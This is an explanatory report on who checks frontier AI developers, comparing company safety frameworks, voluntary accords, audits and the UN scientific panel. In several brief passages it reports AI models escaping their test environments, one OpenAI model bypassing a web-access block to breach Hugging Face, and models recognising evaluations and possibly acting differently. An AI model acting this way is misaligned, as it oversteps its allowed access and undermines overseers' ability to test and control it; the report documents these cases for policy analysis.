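# Independent scientific assessment and oversight of AI, compared with industry self-regulation and voluntary codes

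## Who checks AI developers, and what the main terms mean

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also run most of the safety tests on them, under rules the companies wrote themselves. Governments, scientists and the public learn the results mainly from what the companies choose to publish. Independent assessment and oversight of AI means giving part of this work to outsiders, such as scientific panels, auditors or public authorities. Several arrangements of this kind already exist in an early form.

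When a company finishes training a new AI model, the program that underlies a product such as a chatbot, its own employees currently judge whether the model is safe to release. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for release. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies' systems already pose.

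OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar chain of command. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Most of the evidence also comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable and "may" ask outside experts for their views. Anthropic must commission an outside review if its trust requests one. Otherwise, it must do so only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a defined degree and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the report's conclusions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre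 GovAI, describes that level of capability as a very high bar.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. The developers had agreed to these tests and still made the final decision on release.

### Four tasks that debate runs together

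A release decision involves four kinds of work: summarising the evidence, testing the system, verifying the company's claims, and deciding what may be released. A body can do any one of these without doing the others.

The 40 members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI synthesise existing research in an annual report. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It gives the panel no power to inspect companies or demand their records. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel rules out any role in setting rules or enforcing standards, so the panel cannot stop the release of an AI system.

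The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, runs evaluations on models that developers agree to share before release. Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe.

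To verify a claim is to check whether it is true. For example, Anthropic is to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy. Because the review doesn't assess outcomes, a clean result would show that the company followed those procedures, but not that its models are safe.

Examples of deciding come from outside frontier AI. The US Food and Drug Administration rules on whether a medical device that uses AI may go on sale. Manufacturers supply the evidence and the agency's reviewers judge it. Rost counts more than 1,250 devices authorised by early 2025. No public body in the United States can decide whether a general-purpose model may be released. European authorities can order a system off the market if it breaks the EU's AI Act, but that power applies after release.

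Mixing up these tasks creates false confidence. When readers see a news report that a government institute "tested" a model before launch, they may think the government approved it, but the British institute, for example, has no power to approve or reject models.

### What the terms mean

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind that of the best model.

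Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce the rules for their own conduct, alone or through an industry body. AI developers typically set out these rules in a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Companies can also change their own rules, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of the changes gave outsiders a larger role. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), an April 2026 revision gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its choice of external reviewers.

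A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made to a government. Breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that such commitments often lack a way to monitor whether companies keep them. They also see advantages in voluntary commitments, which let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal and follow one approach across countries with different laws.

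A code of conduct is a written set of practices that companies may sign. The G7 group of large economies and Canada have each issued purely voluntary codes. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also optional, but it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, whose duties are mandatory. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI.

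A scientific assessment is an expert review of existing evidence, written to inform decisions without prescribing them. "Assessment" alone can mislead, since Brundage and colleagues use it more broadly for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or a company, including hands-on testing.

In a third-party audit, an outside organisation uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices. Access to that information distinguishes an auditor from an outside critic, however expert. An audit also needs a standard to measure the company against. Brundage and colleagues observe that if a company claims only that it thought about safety before launch, confirming the claim is worth little. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against laws and good industry practice as well as the companies' own statements.

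Oversight is continuing supervision by a body that can require information or action, rather than only report findings. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: others can observe what an actor does, the actor must justify its conduct before a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. A scientific assessment or an audit can help greatly with the first condition, but imposing consequences requires someone with power.

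### Three meanings of "independent"

In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to President Biden's administration that included testing "carried out in part by independent experts", according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The announcement left open who would pay those experts, who would choose them and what they would be allowed to see. A checker may be independent in one of these respects but not in the others.

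Financial independence means that an auditor's income does not depend on its verdict. Brundage and colleagues argue that paying the same fee whatever the result is not enough, because an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on a favourable report. In other fields, rules treat an auditor's independence as at risk when a single client supplies more than about 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. With so few frontier developers to audit, a specialist firm could find it hard to stay below that threshold.

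Independence in appointment means that the company being examined does not choose its examiner. The UN panel is the most independent in this sense. The Secretary-General selected 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them, with no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

Independence in access means that the checker can reach the relevant evidence without relying on the company's goodwill. This sense is the easiest to overlook, because a scientist with no ties to industry looks independent even when working only from documents that a company chose to publish. Three existing or planned checkers show how a checker can be independent in one sense but not in another.

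| Checker | Money | Appointment | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that donors, including companies, must make in public | UN Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Existing research; no right to company records |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Government | Models that developers agree to share |
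| Outside reviewer of an Anthropic risk report | No financial interest in Anthropic; income must not depend entirely on AI companies | Anthropic selects, its trust approves | The company's report, almost unredacted |

Of the three, the Anthropic reviewer sees the most confidential material but has the weakest claim to being independently appointed. The UN panel sees the least confidential material and has the strongest claim to independent appointment. The reviewer's access is still limited, because Anthropic promises only to share a report written by its own staff and to set aside some time for answering questions.

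### Information asymmetry and regulatory capture

Information asymmetry is the gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what outsiders can find out. A developer knows the conditions of its tests, which results it left out, and which models it uses internally but doesn't sell. An outsider usually knows none of this. According to Brundage and colleagues, the result is that companies have the access but lack credibility because they have an interest in the answer, while many credible outsiders lack access.

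The gap also distorts competition. If buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, careless developers can make the same safety claims at lower cost. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, and they already withhold some details, such as how a model might help with biological weapons, because publishing them could help criminals.

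Full disclosure would not solve the whole problem. Some models show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. If it does, the developer does not fully know what it has built either. Rost concludes that access to a model's internal parameters and training logs does not resolve this, whereas disclosure would largely restore oversight of a simple statistical tool, such as those some American courts consult in sentencing.

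Policymakers face an evidence dilemma because they need evidence to act, but clear evidence may come too late. Brundage and colleagues note that in many industries, rigorous outside scrutiny began only after major disasters.

Regulatory capture is the process by which a supervising body comes to serve the industry it supervises. It can happen without bribery. The body may hire from the industry, its staff may hope to work there later, or it may depend on companies for technical knowledge, and it may gradually come to see problems as the companies do. Information asymmetry makes capture more likely, because an agency that cannot find things out for itself has to ask the companies. The British institute is at risk, though capture has not been proven there, because developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. Rost reports critics' complaints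 that the drafting of the EU's code of practice favoured industry over civil society groups. A common safeguard is a cooling-off period, a required gap before someone may move between a company and the body that checks it. This is harder to apply in AI, where few people have the necessary expertise and many of them hold shares in the developers.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
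- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its safety framework.
- November 2023: The UK government founds its AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- June 2024: The European Union adopts the AI Act.
- January 2025: The US government revokes the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes its scientific panel on AI.
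- February 2026: The General Assembly appoints the panel's members.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign a new White House accord on AI.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes deadlines for the accord's commitments.

### Four positions and where they part

There are four competing views on who should check AI developers. Supporters of self-regulation would leave this mainly to the developers, who know their systems best, and hold them to public promises and codes. Supporters of international scientific panels want a shared account of the evidence that no company or single government controls. A third group wants outside auditors with access to company information, and a fourth wants public bodies with legal power to demand information and stop a release.

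The positions overlap in practice. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies that signed the 2026 accord later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but that the pledges remain voluntary. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing but say that it complements regulation and does not replace it. Anthropic itself writes that its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties judged every frontier developer's case for safety.

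The four camps have disagreements that evidence can at least narrow. They disagree about whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce, what the record of self-regulation in other industries implies for AI, and whether an auditor can be trusted when the company it audits pays its fees. Another question is whether researchers on scientific panels can influence governments and companies while staying independent of them. Every proposal for outside checking also assumes that outsiders can measure the risks once they have access.

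## The case for self-regulation and voluntary codes

Defenders of self-regulation base their case more on the state of the technology than on trust in companies. Few people outside the developers have worked closely with the newest AI systems, and the systems change faster than legislatures usually act. Defenders conclude that developers should work out safety rules first and governments should legislate later, if at all.

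### Why leave it to the developers?

After signing a safety accord with six companies in September 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The employees who train a model know what went into it, usually see its failures first and can change it before release. An outside inspector would need their help to do the same work.

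News on the day of the signing complicated this argument. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's staff saw the danger first, as defenders of self-regulation would expect, but their warnings did not determine what the company did. Developers' knowledge of their models is a good reason for them to run tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide how to act on the results.

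The second attraction of self-regulation is speed. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the AI proposals a House task force published in December 2024. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The duties on developers of those models took effect only in August 2025, whereas the White House obtained its first set of company promises within eight months of ChatGPT's release. However, Johnson also blamed an "elusive" consensus, a political problem that would slow legislation on any subject.

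Defenders of self-regulation also worry that an early law may lock in a bad test. Their usual example is computing power. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. When lawmakers chose that number, it was a fair proxy for what a model could do. Developers have since learned to get more ability out of smaller training runs, and to improve answers by letting a model work longer on each question, which the count of training operations doesn't include. The Act does let the Commission change the threshold, so a law can allow for correction if its drafters anticipate the need.

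France, Germany and Italy made a version of this argument in 2023, during the negotiations over the Act. They backed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, according to the auditing firm BABL AI's summary of Reuters reporting. They objected to imposing untested norms. Under their proposal, the law would require companies to have a code of conduct, but the companies would write most of it.

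Letting companies try several tests has some value if nobody knows which one is right, as Wang and colleagues recognise. The industry's own description of its methods supports this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards against three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research or improve themselves. It calls such safeguards "nascent", so a legislator who had to choose among them in 2025 would have been guessing. But defenders of self-regulation tend to say less about the fact that immature safeguards are also a reason for caution about releasing the models that need them.

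In Washington, these arguments come with a concern about economic growth and competition. The Trump administration's AI strategy, *Winning the Race* (2025), warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. He wants it to assess risks while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). A June 2026 executive order on testing new models likewise relies on companies' cooperation. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing".

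The administration supports binding rules on AI harms to children, though it prefers voluntary commitments for frontier safety. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) asked Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. One possible explanation for the difference is that legislators find harms to children easier to describe than frontier risks.

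### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House commitments of July 2023 set the pattern. Crowell's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, names the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company made eight promises:

- test models for dangerous abilities and other risks before release, using both staff and outside experts
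- share information about risks with other companies and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop ways to tell users when sound or images come from AI
- publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them
- give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
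- build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a company has published a report on a model, but would find it much harder to tell whether the company has failed to "prioritize" research. Most of the promises also applied only to models more powerful than the best ones of mid-2023, which left out existing products. The document said the companies intended the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the signatories and the Biden administration presented them as a temporary measure until legislation.

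The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were narrower and more demanding. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out three outcomes for companies to achieve: managing the risks of their frontier models, holding themselves accountable for doing so, and being suitably open with outsiders, including governments.

The central mechanism is the safety framework, in which each company states a threshold for intolerable risk. The company promises not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below that threshold. The signatories agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

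The Seoul commitments are also the best evidence for the claim that companies in different countries can easily adopt the same voluntary code. The first 16 signatories included companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. A treaty binding developers in all those countries would have needed years of negotiation and might well have failed. Wide agreement required letting each company choose its own threshold. Companies were invited to consider their home governments' views, but two companies could still both keep the commitment while accepting very different levels of danger.

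### The industry's own body

Five days after the 2023 White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund the forum, and its staff work with company specialists to write technical reports on topics such as testing and safeguards. The members have also agreed to tell one another about certain vulnerabilities and threats.

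Rival companies in an industry body may be more willing to disclose a weakness to each other under an agreed procedure than to publish it, and the body's engineers can revise a technical report far more quickly than a parliament can amend a statute. However, the forum is more like a professional association than a regulator. It does not license or fine developers, and its members would have to agree to any stronger role.

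That role may be growing anyway. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the White House task force will now communicate with the companies through the forum instead of with each one separately. This would save both sides time and let the companies agree on a common position before officials hear from any of them.

### From company policy to law

Defenders of self-regulation often argue that companies develop practices voluntarily and legislators then copy what works. Safety frameworks are their strongest example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, when no law anywhere required it. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Within about two years, European and American lawmakers had written the idea into law.

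| Date | Document | Who is to have a safety framework | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic, by its own choice | No legal penalty as such |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | No legal penalty as such |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Companies that signed, as a way to comply with the AI Act | Possible fines under the AI Act |
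| September 2025 | California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | Civil penalties |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Civil penalties |

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) and California's law both clearly resemble the voluntary frameworks that companies had already written. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory adopts a framework, defines levels of risk it will not accept and describes how it will stay below them. California's law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework. When a company objected that the task was impossible, legislators or officials could point to existing documents.

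Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who study regulation, made a case for this kind of law in 2003. They argued that governments sometimes do better to require firms to plan for risks than to prescribe equipment or results. They thought this approach suited industries where firms differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure the outcome. Frontier AI fits that description well. The approach is still regulation, though, because a firm that makes no plan breaks the law.

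The history supports self-regulation less well in two respects. First, legislators added duties that companies had not generally taken on themselves. California, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects employee whistleblowers. Second, Anthropic, a leading author of voluntary rules, endorsed the Californian bill in September 2025 partly because, without a legal requirement, competition could tempt developers to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes.

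Legislators also copied a weakness of the voluntary frameworks, since the Californian law obliges a developer to follow its framework but lets the developer choose most of the thresholds in it. A stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that rules for such a young technology had to be adaptable. Voluntary frameworks probably both sped up regulation and helped companies avoid a tougher kind, though it is hard to tell from this record. Meta refused to sign even the softer EU code in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act.

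### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The most recent large experiment in self-regulation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six of the technology executives he met at the White House that day. Over the summer, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into, or reached, computer systems outside their test environments, and some AI leaders had called for slower development.

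The official text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a document that Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it has two pages, one of which holds the signatures. Trump signed it along with five chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Elon Musk (xAI). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. The White House's later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which had all signed in 2023, were not among the six companies.

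webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
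2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and other large firms use a similar arrangement, in which one group runs the controls, other groups check those controls, and all of them report to the board. The design has merit because an employee who finds a fault can reach the board without going through the manager responsible for it. The accord is also more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company should do what.

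*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes, however, that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that existing safeguards do not always work. In one case, an OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A promise to have internal controls would not have prevented this, since OpenAI already had them. The outside auditor and the board committee matter more because they could discover that the controls are failing.

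The accord had no dates at first. They were added nine weeks later, on 3 December, after the companies met members of the task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House statement, and Stan gives the full schedule.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
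| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must all be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

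The order of these steps is odd. A company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably judge it against. Its board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, even though no audit has to be finished by then. This may be unavoidable in a schedule that starts from nothing, and an auditor hired early could help improve the standards. But a company could meet every deadline by the end of January without anyone outside it having reached a conclusion about any of its models.

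The accord also has no penalty and no enforcer. Faisal adds that the White House has not defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are to monitor. As published, the accord has the auditor report to the board committee and does not require the company to show the findings to the government or the public. It does not say what makes an auditor independent, which is an important omission when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

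### What "morally binding" was taken to mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as Basu reports, compared it to a constitution. Reporters took "morally binding" to mean that the companies had accepted an obligation with no legal force. Mascellino writes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce the promises.

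Those involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". The accord is compatible with either view, since it says that it may make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations over time. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. In comments that Duball quotes, he called for "robust legal liability", regulation, and changes to the race between developers.

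A moral obligation can still influence companies if someone powerful is watching. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's four leaders warned AI companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It also describes two measures to support the warning. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to give the government early notice of breaches, hacks and other problems. Officials may therefore learn of some failures they would otherwise have missed. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. A president can hurt a company informally, such as by criticising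 it publicly or withdrawing government business, but these penalties are unpredictable and can fall on a company for being out of favour as easily as for acting unsafely.

### Could consumer-protection law reach a broken promise?

A voluntary promise that carries no penalty of its own may still fall under general law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions.

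The FTC has long applied this rule to privacy policies, including those that no law required. Facebook settled one such case in 2011, after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. As in this case, the FTC often obtains only an order to stop after a first deception, and can seek large fines if the company breaks that order.

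If an AI developer told business customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, when it had hired no auditor, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case, because the statement is false and customers might well rely on it. A missed deadline under the accord would be much harder to pursue. A company that only said it would "aim" to do something has not clearly broken its word by failing. A promise about the future is usually deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it, or kept repeating it after it no longer meant to. The FTC would also have to show that an accord signed with a president mattered to customers, and a company that has openly withdrawn a promise is no longer deceiving anyone by not keeping it.

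Courts have reached different conclusions about comparable statements. In 2002, California's highest court allowed a consumer-protection suit against Nike to proceed over the company's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike later settled. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by investors that Hewlett-Packard had misled them by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive had broken. The judges considered the code more aspirational than factual. The accord contains both kinds of language, and the part about hiring an auditor is the closest to a factual claim.

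Someone would also have to bring the case. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the task force. That could make the agency better informed about broken promises, or more reluctant to embarrass a programme that its chairman helps to run. Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. But in July 2026 the agency was collecting comments on a draft policy about the accuracy of AI systems, which Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, attacked as a way to punish chatbots for "woke" answers. If he is right, consumer-protection law could become a political tool while doing little for safety.

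State law may offer a surer route to enforcement. California's frontier AI law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their published frameworks. The accord is a separate document, but if a company adds the accord's audit or board review to its framework, falsely claiming to have carried out either one could violate state law.

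### When a promise becomes costly

The main objection to self-regulation is that a company can withdraw a promise just when it begins to matter. Promises are easy to keep while they match what a company would do anyway, but keeping one may later mean delaying a valuable product while a rival goes ahead. Critics most often cite Anthropic's rewriting of its own safety policy in 2026 as an example. The sums at stake are large. Basu reports that in the week of the accord, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

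Defenders reply that the freedom to change a promise is useful. If a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, they argue, a company should be able to drop it quickly and explain why publicly, so that others can judge the reason. This is a fair answer to people who object to any change, but it is less persuasive when the company that benefits from relaxing a rule also decides whether the rule was mistaken. California's law takes a middle course by letting developers revise their frameworks but requiring them to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days.

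Reputation is also supposed to hold companies to voluntary codes. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and a developer that sells to banks or hospitals has a commercial reason to seem reliable. There are signs of companies accepting some cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of the accord that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But reputation only deters breaches that outsiders can see, and customers can punish a company only if they have a better alternative, which they lack if every leading developer relaxes the same promise.

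A stronger reply relies on the possibility that law will follow. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and self-regulation, and turn to harsher measures against firms that abuse that trust. Cooperation costs everyone less, and firms have a reason to cooperate because they know harsher measures will follow if they don't. On this view the accord is a sensible first step, provided that the companies expect tougher treatment if they fail to honor it.

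AI companies have little reason to expect binding federal regulation. Trump still opposes new federal legislation on AI safety, and his June order disclaims any power to license models. Most of the legal pressure on the companies comes from the EU and from states such as California and New York, and some members of Congress have tried to override the states' AI laws. If Congress overrides those laws without replacing them with a federal one, American developers will face much less of the legal threat that, on Ayres and Braithwaite's account, makes self-regulation work.

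## The case for international scientific panels

Governments depend more on what AI developers report about themselves when developers have fewer legal duties. To give governments another source, supporters of international scientific panels propose a standing group of experts, answerable to neither the companies nor any single state, who would review the available research and report the findings to every government.

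### Why a body outside companies and governments?

Governments have to make decisions about AI before the science is complete. An education ministry has to decide whether pupils may use chatbots, and a parliament whether to regulate developers. If they do nothing, the companies decide for them. The evidence changes quickly, often conflicts and may not fit local conditions, as the United Nations (2026) noted when its panel published its first report.

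Most governments also lack the staff to sort through this evidence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that most countries, including many rich ones, do not have the expertise to assess the most capable models. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91 percent of these models, so people with hands-on knowledge of them probably work mostly for companies in two countries. A shared assessment would help other governments most, since few of them could afford their own testing institute. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

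Developers hold much of the evidence and have an interest in how others interpret it. If a test shows that a model gives a beginner some help with making a biological weapon, one reader may conclude that the developer should delay the release, and another that a filter is enough. A developer that needs the revenue has a motive to prefer the filter, even if every number it publishes is accurate. Governments also have motives. Some want to attract data centres or protect a national champion, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to accept the other's verdict on its companies' models.

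Supporters conclude that a body outside both should state what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. The UN panel's treatment of jobs is an example. Its members cite American data showing a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A lobbyist could quote only one of the two. The members suggest that differences between the countries' institutions may matter, and conclude that research does not yet settle the question.

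A panel can correct a self-serving reading of published evidence. However, it cannot assess information that a company has withheld until someone else obtains it.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence dilemma governments face. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Regulators of any new technology face a similar choice, but evidence about AI goes out of date unusually fast. The UN panel cites measurements in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become three to eight times as long in a year, and few people may still use the systems a careful study describes by the time it is published.

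Biological weapons are an example of the dilemma. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. A government that required proof of danger before acting would still have been waiting in July 2026, when the UN panel reported that AI was gradually lowering the expertise required but that the extent of the risk remained poorly understood.

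A panel cannot remove the dilemma, since it summarises research instead of carrying it out. But it can get findings to the officials who need them sooner. It can also grade the evidence, so that a government might require companies to report on a suspected danger and reserve a ban for a well-established one. Forecasts can partly substitute for evidence that does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to set out possible paths to 2030, in which progress slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates sharply. A minister can ask whether a policy would make sense in each case.

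### How the UN panel came about

An advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed a UN panel. Governments took up the proposal in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote.

When the UN General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The American delegate called the panel and the forum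 that discusses its work a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition.

The American objection misdescribes the panel, which cannot regulate anything, but it is more plausible as a prediction. The founding resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss the panel's report. The resolution asks the chairs of the 2027 meeting to seek "common understandings" on priorities for international governance. Agreed findings make international rules easier to negotiate, so a government that wants no such rules has reason to worry about them.

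The panel's 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, serve as individuals until February 2029. Two are American and two are Chinese. The co-chairs, whom the members elected in March 2026, are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations says its officials do not review or approve the panel's findings, though *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed leading AI companies.

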